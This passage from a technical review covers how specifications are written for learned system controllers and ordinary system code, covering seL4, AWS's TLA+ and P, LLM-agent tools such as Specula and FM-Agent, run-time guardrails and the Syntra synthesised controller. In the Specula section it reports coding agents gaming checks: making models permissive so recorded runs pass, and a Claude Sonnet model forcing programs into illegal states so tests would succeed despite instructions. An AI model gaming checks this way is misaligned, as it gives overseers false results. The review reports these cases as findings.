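A rule extracted from a network describes what the network does, so the network's compliance with the rule does not show that its behaviour is right. The thresholds that whiRL 2.0 computed had the same weakness. Somebody has to compare the rule with an independent standard. For the missing bitrates, that standard was the score on a steady link, supported by three other algorithms. For MNIST, it is the human labels. At δ = 0.99, 24 of the 10,000 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. If a verifier approved those patterns,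 it would guarantee answers that disagree with the labels, although some MNIST labels are doubtful. For a controller, the "class" of each state could only be the action that the network chose, which is not an independent standard.

An omission is especially easy to overlook. Pensieve hardly ever chooses 1200, so there would be few examples of that choice to mine for a pattern. The only sign of the fault would be a missing or poorly supported rule, which a person would have to notice.

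Patterns are also tied to one set of weights. After retraining, n₄ may respond to something else, so a developer has to mine and verify the patterns again. Jin and colleagues object that patterns depend on the network's architecture and scale poorly to larger models. Scale may matter less here, since Pensieve has less than half as many neurons as the MNIST network. A tree's rules refer to inputs, so a developer could check the old rules against the retrained network to see what changed. The developer would still have to decide whether each change was an improvement.

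Reading a rule out of a network may take less effort than inventing one. Nobody had to think of a requirement about middle bitrates in advance, because six counts were enough to raise the question. A tree with 200 leaves is harder to review. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) used Trustee, a successor to Metis, to build a tree for Gelato, a newer learned video controller. The tree had 195 decision points, or 61 after pruning, and the explanation of a single choice still involved seven conditions on different inputs and times. They did not measure how long an operator needs to read such a tree. A list of 480 neurons means nothing to an operator, and Geng and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

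Patterns may be more useful as a warning. If an input doesn't follow the pattern for the network's answer, the system could treat it as unfamiliar and hand the decision to a conventional algorithm. Geng and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, a large image classifier that current verifiers can't handle. Their patterns rejected every adversarial image the team generated. But each pattern covered only about 40 per cent of its class's training images, so the warning would also flag most ordinary photographs. A looser pattern would cause fewer false alarms but accept more unfamiliar inputs, as the minimal pattern did with the dead connection.

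### Explanations in an operator's vocabulary

Patel and colleagues try to make explanations easier to read by replacing conditions on raw inputs with concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer". A language model reads survey papers and proposes concepts, and an operator edits the list. The final lists have 16 concepts for video streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for detecting denial-of-service attacks. The language model also describes recorded inputs in words, and a program scores how closely each description matches each concept.

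Their tool, Agua, then trains a small model to predict these scores from the controller's internal values. It also learns weights for the predicted scores, so that their weighted sum reproduces the controller's decision. The weights show which concepts contributed most. Agua matched Gelato's decisions in 98 per cent of test cases and Aurora's in 94 per cent. Trustee's full tree matched Gelato's decisions in 95 per cent of cases but Aurora's in only 22 per cent.

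In one test, an operator noticed without Agua's help that Aurora's throughput fluctuated on a stable link. Agua then attributed the drops to "rapidly increasing latency", which suggested that Aurora was misjudging delay. Patel and colleagues added average latency as an input, lengthened the history from 10 to 15 intervals and changed two training settings. The new version held a steady rate near the link's capacity. Because they made all the changes at once, the test doesn't show which of them fixed the fault.

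Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Agua offers no exact guarantees and that its explanation may differ from the controller's actual reasoning. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that Agua assumes its list of concepts is complete and provides no way to check this. A plausible explanation can therefore be incomplete. A verifier also can't use Agua's explanations directly, because an expert would first have to formalise concepts such as "rapidly increasing latency".

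## Specifications for ordinary system code: measured costs by hand and with language-model agents

The researchers who wrote specifications for learned components did not report how long the work took. For ordinary, hand-written system software, the available figures range from months of expert time for an operating system kernel to a few hours of computing by a language model.

### Seven months of specification and eleven years of proof

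seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, set out what it cost to prove that its C code does what its specification demands. They worked with two specifications. The abstract one states what each kernel operation must do. The executable one adds how, and a program translates it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.

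| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| The kernel itself (Haskell prototype and C code) | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 3 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification meets the abstract one | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code meets the executable specification | 3 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

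By a rough estimate, the two specifications accounted for about 5 per cent of the specification and proof work specific to seL4. For a later specification, which describes the kernel in terms of access rights, Klein and colleagues tracked every contributor's effort week by week. Writing it took 7.2 person-months, and proving that it fits the abstract specification took 17.2.

The four months spent on the abstract specification understate the effort needed to produce one that people can rely on. The first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design. Four fifths of the work on that proof went into invariants, which are properties that stay true as the kernel runs. This work is listed as proof in the table, but it included identifying each property and stating it precisely.

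For a small neural network, by contrast, a verifier does the proof without human help, often within minutes, so the specification makes up most of the human work. The seL4 team also had an advantage over Pensieve's experts because they had designed the kernel themselves and knew what each operation was for.

### Amazon's engineers and TLA+

Most companies can't spend 11 person-years on a proof. Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services have checked designs instead of code. They use TLA+, a language based on simple logic and set theory, to describe every sequence of steps a system may take and the properties it must keep. A program called a model checker can then search those sequences for a violation.

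Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines. Their paper, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, reports that engineers at all levels learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some on evenings and weekends. By 2015, Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems.

Their best-documented case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed its replication learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data. The bug had gone unnoticed through design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. The checker later found two further bugs, both serious, in other algorithms.

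Amazon's newer paper, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams, probably because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The earlier figure of two to three weeks to learn TLA+ may therefore describe unusually keen engineers. Since 2019 Amazon has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a design as communicating state machines, a form that Amazon's developers already know. The team behind Amazon's S3 storage service used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write.

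Checking a design doesn't guarantee that the code follows it. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, which checks logs from running systems against the P specification. Brooker and Desai say this makes the effort of writing a specification much more valuable. They also expect language models to soon help developers write specifications.

### How Specula works

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, have handed the whole job to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read code, write code and run tools. Some of the same researchers had earlier written TLA+ specifications for two systems by hand, which took months. Specula starts from a system's repository, meaning its code together with its documents, tests, bug reports and revision history. It then works through six steps:

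1. Collect the invariants. Agents look for properties that must hold in every state, and must cite evidence for each one.
2. Build a model in TLA+ of what the code does. The model keeps any behaviour that affects an invariant and leaves out the rest. For a table that many threads share, it includes the markers and pointers in each slot but not the formula that assigns items to slots.
3. Derive smaller models for risky scenarios. One such model replaces a whole leader election with a single step and allows no crashes, so that the search can concentrate on outdated reads.
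4. Compare the models with the code. Agents add logging to the real system, run it, and check that the model allows every recorded run.
5. Search each scenario for a state that breaks an invariant.
6. Reproduce the violation. Agents write a test that forces the real program through the same sequence of events, for example by adding pauses.

The first step involves more than copying invariants from a textbook. Many of the 48 systems that Cheng and colleagues checked use Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs on several servers. In the usual version, an entry counts as committed only once most servers have it on disk. The database MongoDB can be set to commit entries that most servers hold only in memory, which is faster, so the textbook invariant would have produced a false alarm. Specula found the change in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker invariant, that no server reports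 an entry as committed before it is in that server's own log.

The comparison in step 4 has a loophole, because a model that allows everything also allows every recorded run. Agents exploited this. In one case they had to make a model of a follower server match its logs, and they let it overwrite the end of its log every time a message arrived. The recorded runs then passed. But the model also let a delayed message delete a committed entry, which the real code does not do. Specula therefore checks each repaired model against the protocol's invariants as well. For code without bugs, the two checks together require

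recorded runs ⊆ runs the model allows ⊆ runs that satisfy the protocol's invariants

In the example, the second check failed, and the agents corrected the model so that the follower overwrites entries only where they conflict.

If the model breaks an invariant, the model, the invariant or the code may be wrong. An agent that mistakes a faulty model for a bug in the code will fail to reproduce the bug in step 6. An agent that mistakes a bug in the code for a faulty model will tighten the model until it forbids something the code does, and step 4 should then reject the model. The check in step 4 is weaker because it works only if a recorded run reaches the forbidden state, which is unlikely for a rare bug. Cheng and colleagues concede that a model can differ from the code in ways they did not catch.

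### What 48 systems cost

Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, including deadlocks, crashes and lost data. Of these, 207 were new. Cheng and colleagues have reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Developers have not confirmed the other 139 new bugs, so the only evidence for them so far comes from Specula itself.

A check took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours, with a median of 3.7, and cost between $19 and $168, with a median of $57. Cheng and colleagues give these figures per system, but they are probably per module, because their detailed comparison covers five systems with 19 modules at an average of $50.73 each. That is $964 in total, or $193 per system, which is more than the reported maximum of $168. Even $193 is far less than months of an expert's salary.

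The agents made many mistakes. Specula had to repair its model for all 48 systems, its invariants for 36 and its logging for 33. Of the violations that reached step 6, 47.5 per cent were real bugs, and 48.8 per cent were false alarms that Specula traced to errors in the model or the invariants. Without these checks, a team using the first draft would have spent about half its time on faults that don't exist.

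Some human work remains. The developers of libgomp, a library that lets programs run on several processor cores at once, asked for help with a new patch, so the researchers ran Specula on it for about six hours. It found one bug in the patch and a deadlock that was at least five years old. People then spent an hour and a half confirming both. Users also have to judge the few cases that the agents can't settle. Specula contains some 5,500 lines of written instructions for its agents and 24,800 lines of supporting code, which it uses for every system it checks.

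This falls short of a proof like seL4's because the model checker searches only to a limited depth and the agents may have left out a property that matters.

### A fast specification and a faithful one

Cheng and colleagues argue that producing a specification is no longer the hard part. A coding agent can write a good-looking specification in seconds, but that specification may not describe the system in the repository. Agents invent paths through the code, simplify how threads interact, or fall back on models of similar protocols from their training data.

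To measure the difference, they gave the same prompts to Specula, to a plain coding agent and to an agent with the official TLA+ tools. All three used the same language model. The first four rows of the table show average scores on SysMoBench, a benchmark for such specifications, with invariants that Cheng and colleagues wrote by hand. Times and costs are averages per module, and the ranges cover the five systems.

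| | Plain agent | Agent with TLA+ tools | Specula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model runs without errors (%) | 79 | 82 | 100 |
| Model matches the code (%) | 70 | 75 | 100 |
| Model satisfies the invariants (%) | 84 | 82 | 100 |
| Bugs found | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| False bug reports | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Time (minutes) | 11–40 | 13–69 | 110–402 |
| Cost ($) | 2–6 | 3–16 | 29–168 |

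All three wrote flawless TLA+, but the plain agents had no way to find out that they had misread the code. They also spent much less, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have found with Specula's budget.

The checks depend on a capable language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none. Sonnet also took 39 false bugs to the reproduction step. It eventually gave up on 33 of them, but for the other six it forced the running program into an illegal state so that the test would succeed, which the instructions explicitly forbid.

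### When the code is wrong

A specification can match the code perfectly and still be useless for finding bugs, because an agent that infers the intended behaviour from the code may write down a bug as a requirement. Scoring specifications by whether a verifier accepts them can't detect this, because the verifier checks only that the program satisfies the specification. If a program wrongly rounds prices down, a specification that requires rounding down will pass. *KBSPEC* (Wang and Sun, 2026) used this score for specifications of Java programs written by language models, and raised the pass rate by 14.7 to 32.3 per cent over existing methods by adding official documentation and lessons from earlier attempts.

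Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, try to avoid this by looking at how the rest of the program uses a function. Their example comes from a C compiler that Anthropic generated with its coding agent. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, but the list is incomplete, so it wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". When a language model wrote a specification from the function's own code, it included the 16 characters as a requirement. Working from the code that calls the function, the model instead required it to recognise every keyword in the C standards, which exposed the bug.

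FM-Agent applies this idea from the top down. It starts with the functions that users call directly and works out what each one expects of the functions it calls in turn. If callers 1 to n guarantee conditions P₁ to Pₙ before the call and rely on Q₁ to Qₙ afterwards, the function's precondition and postcondition are

P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

Taken literally, this demands too much. Suppose a function doubles a number. One caller passes only positive numbers and relies on a positive result, while another passes only negative numbers and relies on a negative one. The formula would require a result that is both positive and negative. The function only needs to satisfy each caller on that caller's own inputs:

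(P₁ ⇒ Q₁) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ ⇒ Qₙ)

Ding and colleagues present their formula only as the basic idea. The conditions are written in ordinary English, and a language model merges them and tries to resolve conflicts.

The language model then goes through each function block by block, works out what must be true after each block, and reports a possible bug if the result doesn't meet the postcondition. FM-Agent next writes an input for the whole program that should trigger the bug, and drops the report if ten attempts fail. On four systems with 277,000 lines of code, all generated by coding agents, it confirmed 522 new bugs in about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

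A simpler version of FM-Agent, which derived specifications only from each function's own code, found 57 bugs in the C compiler, while the full version found 339. However, the simpler version also lacked the block-by-block reasoning, so using callers may account for much less than the whole difference. For the functions at the top, which have no callers, FM-Agent relies on the code and on general knowledge, such as the C standard. The compiler tests compare results with the output of GCC, an established C compiler. Where no such independent reference exists, the tests use the generated specification itself, so a wrong specification could lead them to confirm a bug that isn't there.

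A third design hides the code from the language model. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe this design for companies that don't want to send confidential code to an outside service. The language model receives a function's interface, its tests, and logs of selected values before and after each call. A checker on the company's own machines then compares the proposed specification with the code and the logs, and returns any counterexample to the language model.

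Eleven of 22 small Java tasks ended with a specification that passed both checks, seven of them at the first attempt. Nine failed because the specification used features that the checker doesn't support, and two because the checker rejected the specification without giving a useful counterexample. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether tests contain enough information. The success count is also less informative than it seems, because a specification that puts very few constraints on the code can pass both checks.

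This design does not catch bugs in the existing code. Suppose a bank's deposit function ignores amounts above 1,000, and the tests use only 3, 5 and 7. The language model might correctly propose that the balance always rises by the amount deposited. The checker would find that a deposit of 2,000 breaks this rule, and the language model would change the rule to fit the code instead of exposing the bug. Liu and colleagues accept this because they treat the existing code as trustworthy. Their specifications are meant to warn engineers when a later change alters the behaviour of a mature system.

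Specula falls between these designs. It draws on bug reports and old fixes as well as the code, and about a fifth of its invariants are properties of the protocol rather than of one implementation. But its agents are also allowed to revise an invariant that the code violates. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, they began with the rule that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. After four counterexamples, each a legitimate situation, they arrived at a correct rule. But agents could explain away a real bug in the same way. Cheng and colleagues require evidence for every revision, but they give no independent count of how many dismissed violations were real bugs.

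### What agents could read around a neural network

Cheng, Ding, Liu and their colleagues tested their tools on ordinary code. Much of what surrounds a learned component is also ordinary code, and agents could probably do some of the work of specifying it. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues' description of Pensieve's surroundings left out the buffer. The missing rule is simple arithmetic that any simulator of a video player must contain, so an agent could find it there. Comparing the description with recorded sessions, as Specula does in step 4, would then show whether the description rules out anything that really happens.

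The network needs no separate model, since a verifier can work directly on the weights. This removes the most common kind of error in Specula, where 60.5 per cent of the mistakes that agents corrected while matching models to code were in the model. Invariants are still needed, but there is little evidence to base them on. Specula drew on code and comments for 87 per cent of its invariants, and on earlier fixes, revision history and tests for 43 per cent. Weights have no comments, and retraining can change all of them at once with no record of why any particular weight changed.

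How much an agent can learn from the calling code depends on the component. If a database searches 1,000 places to either side of a learned index's prediction, an agent can read the permitted error from the code, which is the specification Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. A video player requires only that Pensieve return one of six bitrates. Pensieve can't return anything else, so it always meets this requirement, even when it chooses a bad bitrate.

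Ding and colleagues briefly suggest that, for programs containing a language model, the instructions in the prompt could serve as the specification of the model's output. Pensieve and Aurora have no prompt, and the closest thing to a written statement of intent is the reward used in training. An agent can read the reward formula, but the formula scores a whole video or connection. In the earlier example of a steady connection, two bitrates earned the same score for the next chunk.

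An agent could learn more than SpecTRA does from the older algorithms that a network replaces, because SpecTRA uses only their inputs and outputs. Where the source code is available, an agent could also read the comments and past bug reports, and might recognise that a cautious choice was a workaround for a problem that no longer exists. Its specification would still reproduce any fault in the algorithms that nobody had noticed.

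Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon could specify that a database never loses data, but not that it never becomes slow. Very short slowdowns are acceptable but long ones are not, and the team knew of no practical way to predict the long ones from a specification. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon now increasingly studies such failures by simulation. Most decisions that congestion controllers and video players make are about performance. By contrast, 99.1 per cent of Specula's invariants describe states that must never occur, and its tests often end in an unmistakable failure, such as a crash or a deadlock.

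Agents may be more useful for examining counterexamples than for writing rules about performance. When a verifier finds an input on which Pensieve breaks a rule, a person currently has to work out whether a player could receive that input. An agent could search the simulator for network conditions that lead to it, much as Specula forces a real program into a predicted failure. A successful replay would show that the situation can arise, though an expert may still have to decide whether the bitrate was wrong. Someone would also have to check that the agent had produced the input through network conditions and had not written it directly into the simulator, as Sonnet did with its six false bugs.

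## Designs that need fewer specifications: run-time guardrails and synthesised controllers

The specifications discussed so far describe what a network should do for particular inputs. A developer can avoid writing many of them by letting the network run and switching it off when the system performs badly, or by building the controller without a network.

### A guardrail for a storage predictor

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails for learned components inside an operating system. A guardrail pairs a property that the running system should have with an action to take when the property doesn't hold.

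Their worked example is LinnOS, which Wei and colleagues used as the basis for their storage latency predictor. If LinnOS predicts that a request will be slow, it cancels the request and sends it to another drive that holds a copy of the data. A false submit is a request that LinnOS predicted would be fast but was slow.

| Part of the guardrail | Setting for LinnOS |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Rate of false submits |
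| Time of the check | Once a second |
| Limit | 5 per cent |
| Response | Switch the network off and use the default policy |
| Overhead | Not measured |

The guardrail takes a few lines, but a developer must also add code to LinnOS. In the conference slides by Saxena and colleagues, one added line records the current rate of false submits in a shared store, and another checks a switch in that store before LinnOS uses a prediction. In their test, average latency fell after the guardrail switched the neural network off.

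Saxena and colleagues don't say whether the rate in this rule is a share of all requests or only of those predicted to be fast, or over what period they average it. Suppose LinnOS handles 1,000 requests, predicts that 800 will be fast, and is wrong about 45 of those. The rate is 4.5 per cent of all requests but 5.6 per cent of those predicted to be fast, and the guardrail responds only to the higher figure.

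The averaging period affects how much harm occurs before the guardrail responds. If the rate is averaged over the last ten seconds and false submits jump from 2 to 20 per cent, the average takes about 1.7 seconds to pass the limit, and the next check may come a second later. By then, a drive that receives 10,000 requests a second could have received over 5,000 by mistake.

The limit also covers only one kind of error, the false submit. A network that predicted "slow" for every request would never cause one, so it would pass while sending all the work elsewhere. The published rule also doesn't switch the network back on. To find out whether the network has recovered, a developer would have to run it in the background and compare its unused predictions with what happens.

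### One limit for many components

Saxena and colleagues list six kinds of property:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs keep roughly the same range and quartiles as in the training data |
| Robust decisions | Small measurement errors don't change a congestion controller's behaviour |
| Outputs within bounds | An allocator never assigns more memory than is available |
| Decision quality | A cache policy does better than removing items at random |
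| Decision overhead | Running the network costs less than its decisions save |
| Fairness and liveness | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

A guardrail can log the problem, return to an older policy, retrain the network offline, or slow down or stop less important programs. Retraining needs protection because a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

The last three properties in the table save the most specification work because they describe results. For example, a developer might require page faults to take less than 2 milliseconds on average over every ten seconds. A page fault occurs when a program needs memory that the operating system has not yet made ready. Separate networks for loading data early, placing it in fast or slow memory and choosing page sizes could all affect this average. One limit covers all three networks, whatever inputs they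 receive, and stays the same after retraining. Saxena and colleagues contrast this approach with SOL, an earlier framework that ties each check to one learned component.

But an average can hide serious failures. If 999 page faults take 0.1 milliseconds each and one takes a second, the average is 1.1 milliseconds and the system passes. When the average exceeds the limit, the developer can't tell from it which of the three networks is responsible, and so must switch off all of them or investigate. The networks may also not be the cause. Saxena and colleagues note that page faults in today's kernels can take hundreds of milliseconds under hand-written policies, so returning to those policies might not help.

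Someone must still choose the limits. Saxena and colleagues expect a program to find many of the quantities to measure, for instance from the training reward, but they say a reasonable limit for fairness depends on the hardware and how people use it. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs. This would save work, but it treats the system's recent behaviour as the standard, so if a network had always been mediocre, its limit would accept that level of performance.

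Comparing the learned policy with a baseline avoids the need for a fixed performance threshold. The slides propose checking every ten seconds that the learned policy performs better than the default one. But only one policy controls the system at a time, so the developer has to estimate how the other would have performed.

Guardrails can also interfere with one another. One guardrail might lower a background program's priority to speed up page faults. The program could then wait more than 100 milliseconds and trigger a second guardrail, which would restore its priority and slow page faults down again. Saxena and colleagues describe such loops as an open problem.

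### From proposal to kernel

The plan is to compile guardrails automatically into small monitors that run inside the kernel. The SIGOPS article on LDOS, by the same group, still lists run-time monitors as a research direction. More recent work provides some related components.

*AKTS* (2026) preloads several scheduling policies into the Linux kernel, which first checks that their code is safe to run. A small language model reads measurements about every 100 milliseconds and chooses a policy by changing one number. The switch takes less than a microsecond, so detecting a problem probably takes far longer than responding to it. The model can still choose a policy that is safe to run but suits the workload badly. The paper describes a guard inside the kernel that could reset the choice without waiting for the model, but does not implement it.

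*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written security policies into kernel monitors. Its distinction between events a monitor can control and events it can only observe also matters for guardrails. For example, a monitor could block an allocation that exceeds the available memory before any harm occurs, but it can only observe that a drive has responded slowly.

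### Three objections to override rules

An override rule corrects individual decisions. For DeepRM, a rule could replace "start a job" with "wait" whenever the cluster is full, which would fix two of the faults the experts found. Wei and colleagues chose verified training over such rules for three reasons, which apply to guardrails to different degrees.

Some properties depend on a series of decisions. A scheduler might keep starting small jobs while a large one waits forever, although each choice looks reasonable. Wei and colleagues see no clear way to write an override rule against this. A guardrail can mostly overcome this problem by measuring how long each job has waited, but it can enforce only a deadline, because no finite observation shows that a job will never start.

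Checking every output takes time, which may cancel the speed gain that justified using the network. A guardrail can check once a second instead, but the system still has to collect the data. LinnOS must keep its count of false submits up to date. The robustness check in the slides runs the network at least twice per decision, because it compares the output on an input with the output on a slightly altered one. Without measurements of this overhead, it is unclear how much of the speed gain remains.

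Finally, developers must keep override rules consistent with the network, and mistakes are easy to make. A limit on waiting time poses little problem because it doesn't refer to the network, but developers must update the check for familiar inputs whenever they retrain on new data, since retraining changes what counts as familiar. LinnOS has a subtler version of the problem because the boundary between "fast" and "slow" depends on the workload. If the workload changes and the boundary doesn't, the measured rate of false submits may no longer be informative.

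A guardrail also needs a fallback that still works. The reference algorithms that SpecTRA used as a source of rules can be that fallback, without anyone having to turn their behaviour into boxes. Their faults matter less here because the algorithms don't limit the network while it performs well.

### Syntra's model and ranked goals

*Syntra* (Pan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses no neural network. A program synthesises the controller from a description of the system and a statement of what counts as good performance. The paper applies this method to live video with very short delays, such as cloud gaming, where a frame that arrives a fraction of a second late is useless. Pensieve, by contrast, can build up a buffer of video chunks.

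Once per round trip, the controller receives the number of bytes that arrived, the number lost, and the sizes of the latest frames. It then decides whether to skip the next frame, what bitrate to request, how many redundant packets to add, which frames those packets protect, and how fast to send.

Syntra's first input is a model written as linear constraints. The model treats the path as a single link with unknown capacity and buffer size. Packets stay in order, and other effects can delay each one by at most one minimum round-trip time, R. If the controller requests frames of x bytes from the video encoder, each frame may be anywhere from x/2 to x bytes. The model assigns no probabilities, so Syntra accounts for every behaviour within these limits.

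The second input ranks the goals:

1. Never lose a frame.
2. Deliver each frame within 2R of encoding once the capacity estimate is fairly precise, and within 4R before that.
3. Skip as few frames as possible.
4. Lower the highest capacity that is still possible.
5. Raise the lowest capacity that is still possible.
6. Maximise average picture quality.

Syntra compares two runs by going down the list until it reaches an item on which they differ. This avoids weights such as the 4.3 for each second of frozen picture in Pensieve's score, but it means one skipped frame outweighs any improvement in quality.

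### Searching against the worst network

The controller cannot see the capacity, so Syntra calculates which values fit the observations. In a simplified link without queues, let A be the number of packets sent in one round, S the number that arrived and C the capacity per round. Pan and colleagues derive

C ≥ S, and if A > S then C ≤ A

If the controller sends 20 packets and 14 arrive, the formula puts the capacity between 14 and 20. This range is wider than necessary, because in this simple case the model implies exactly 14. The full model gives similar ranges for capacity, buffer space and queue length. Deriving these formulas took up to a week of computing, but Pan and colleagues had not needed to repeat it in over a year.

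Syntra then treats control as a game in which the network makes the worst permitted reply to each decision. Suppose the capacity is between 10 and 20 packets, and a frame fills 10 packets. Sending only those 10 is safe, but they would arrive at any capacity in that range, so the controller learns nothing about the capacity. Sending 16 packets of video would test the link, but up to six could be lost, leaving a frame incomplete. The controller can instead add six redundant packets to the original 10, coded so that any 10 of the 16 are enough to rebuild the frame.

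With this last option, no frame is lost even if only ten packets arrive. If any packets go missing, the highest possible capacity falls from 20 to 16, which improves goal 4. The worst case is therefore that all 16 arrive, which leaves the upper limit at 20 but raises the lower limit from 10 to 16, so this option does better than the cautious one on goal 5. Deadlines and queues aside, this is why the controllers Syntra produces test the link with redundant packets rather than larger frames.

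The real search looks six decisions and six replies ahead. It examines between 10,000 and 100,000 positions for each starting situation and borrows methods from chess programs to discard moves that can't affect the result. Because this is too slow for live use, Syntra solves many situations beforehand and fits a decision tree to the answers, much as Metis fits one to Pensieve's choices. The tree decides in under a millisecond. Apart from deriving the formulas, the process takes three to four hours on one processor core.

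### Measured performance

Pan and colleagues compared Syntra with three hand-designed systems: WebRTC with Google's congestion control (GCC), WebRTC with the older Vegas algorithm, and Salsify, which coordinates video encoding with the sending rate. The table gives results on recordings from AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon mobile networks, in that order.

| System | 95th-percentile delay (ms) | Median picture quality (dB) | Frames per second |
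|---|---|---|---|
| Syntra | 282 / 303 / 259 | 16.2 / 16.3 / 19.3 | 26 / 24 / 28 |
| WebRTC-GCC | 2,250 / 2,212 / 1,485 | 13.8 / 14.0 / 15.4 | 24 / 24 / 27 |
| WebRTC-Vegas | 1,926 / 6,278 / 12,283 | 7.3 / 14.0 / 15.6 | 24 / 21 / 24 |
| Salsify | 3,348 / 590 / 249 | 16.3 / 16.3 / 21.0 | 14 / 16 / 18 |

Syntra's delay is 5.7 to 8 times lower than GCC's. Salsify's performance is closer to Syntra's. On the Verizon recording, Salsify has slightly lower delay and better picture quality than Syntra, but it delivers far fewer frames, partly because its encoder can't exceed 20 frames per second.

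Three tests on artificial links removed that difference by running both systems at 20 frames per second. Syntra's 95th-percentile delay was 34 to 44 per cent lower than Salsify's, but Syntra's median picture quality was also lower, by 0.3 to 1.3 decibels. This fits the ranking of the goals, which puts picture quality last.

Pan and colleagues argue that learned controllers depend on conditions resembling their training data, while their own controller keeps working on links that break its assumptions. The mobile recordings support the second claim, since the capacity of some recorded links swings between 20 megabits and 100 kilobits per second. They did not test a learned controller, so whether a neural network would do better or worse on the same links remains untested.

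Syntra also offers no formal guarantee. It considers only a limited set of actions and stops after six decisions along each path. The final tree reproduces all of its training examples, but nobody verifies it. People can at least read the tree, which fills less than two pages of pseudocode in its published version. A careful reader can spot mistakes in it, such as a routine for the sending rate that returns the number of redundant packets.

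### The expert work that remains

Building the model took expert knowledge. Pan and colleagues adapted the network part from earlier research on proving properties of congestion control. They chose the limit on delay variation and checked that the range for frame sizes held for most frames from their encoder. Another encoder may need different numbers. They also knew that encoders handle sudden changes poorly, so they let the target bitrate change by at most a factor of two per step.

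Pan and colleagues arrived at the ranked goals through "many rounds of experimentation". In one revision, they slowed updates to the highest possible capacity until tests came about once a second, because testing a link near its limit can force the controller to skip frames. They also note that a user could swap frame rate and picture quality in the ranking, so somebody has to decide what viewers prefer, as with Pensieve.

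A person must also choose the available actions. A uniform grid left out some important ones, so Pan and colleagues added sending rates calculated from the estimated capacity, buffer and queue. They also cut the network's possible moves from 64 to eight after finding that the worst ones were nearly always at the extremes.

A failed search for a controller can be informative. Tightening the delay limit from four propagation delays to three produced a controller that had to skip frames every time it tested the link. The researchers conjecture that no controller could avoid this under their model. If a neural network fails to meet a specification, by contrast, its developers can't easily tell whether the specification is impossible to meet or the training was poor.

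The goals don't mention other senders, and Syntra does not guarantee them a fair share of the link. A guardrail on the sending machine couldn't easily enforce fair sharing, because it can't observe what other machines receive.

Language models can also write code to replace the neural network. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* tests generated code for congestion control in Linux. The researchers wrote a fixed template for the parts that the kernel requires and ran the generated logic in a separate, restricted program, because a bug in the kernel can crash the machine. Readable code is easier to inspect than a network's weights, but someone still has to define good performance before a program can search for code that achieves it.

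### Thresholds in operation or a model beforehand

For LinnOS, a developer can write the guardrail in minutes, but for as long as the system runs, someone has to revise the limit for new drives and workloads, find out why it fails, and keep the fallback ready. Most of the work for Syntra comes before the first video plays. Changing the goals then takes another few hours of computing, and changing the model may require deriving the formulas again. Neither paper reports how many hours people spent on this work.

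The choice also depends on whether developers can model the system. Pan and colleagues could describe a network path with one link and a few limits. Saxena and colleagues consider such models difficult to develop for an operating system, where many policies affect one another. They add that any model is an approximation, so developers would need to monitor the running system anyway.

Syntra's controller already produces a signal for that purpose. When no fixed capacity and buffer size can explain the recent observations, it discards the oldest ones until some fixed pair can. A developer could count how often this happens and switch to a simpler controller when the count gets too high. The developer would still have to choose a threshold, but the count would show directly that the model no longer fits the network, possibly before the video freezes for viewers.
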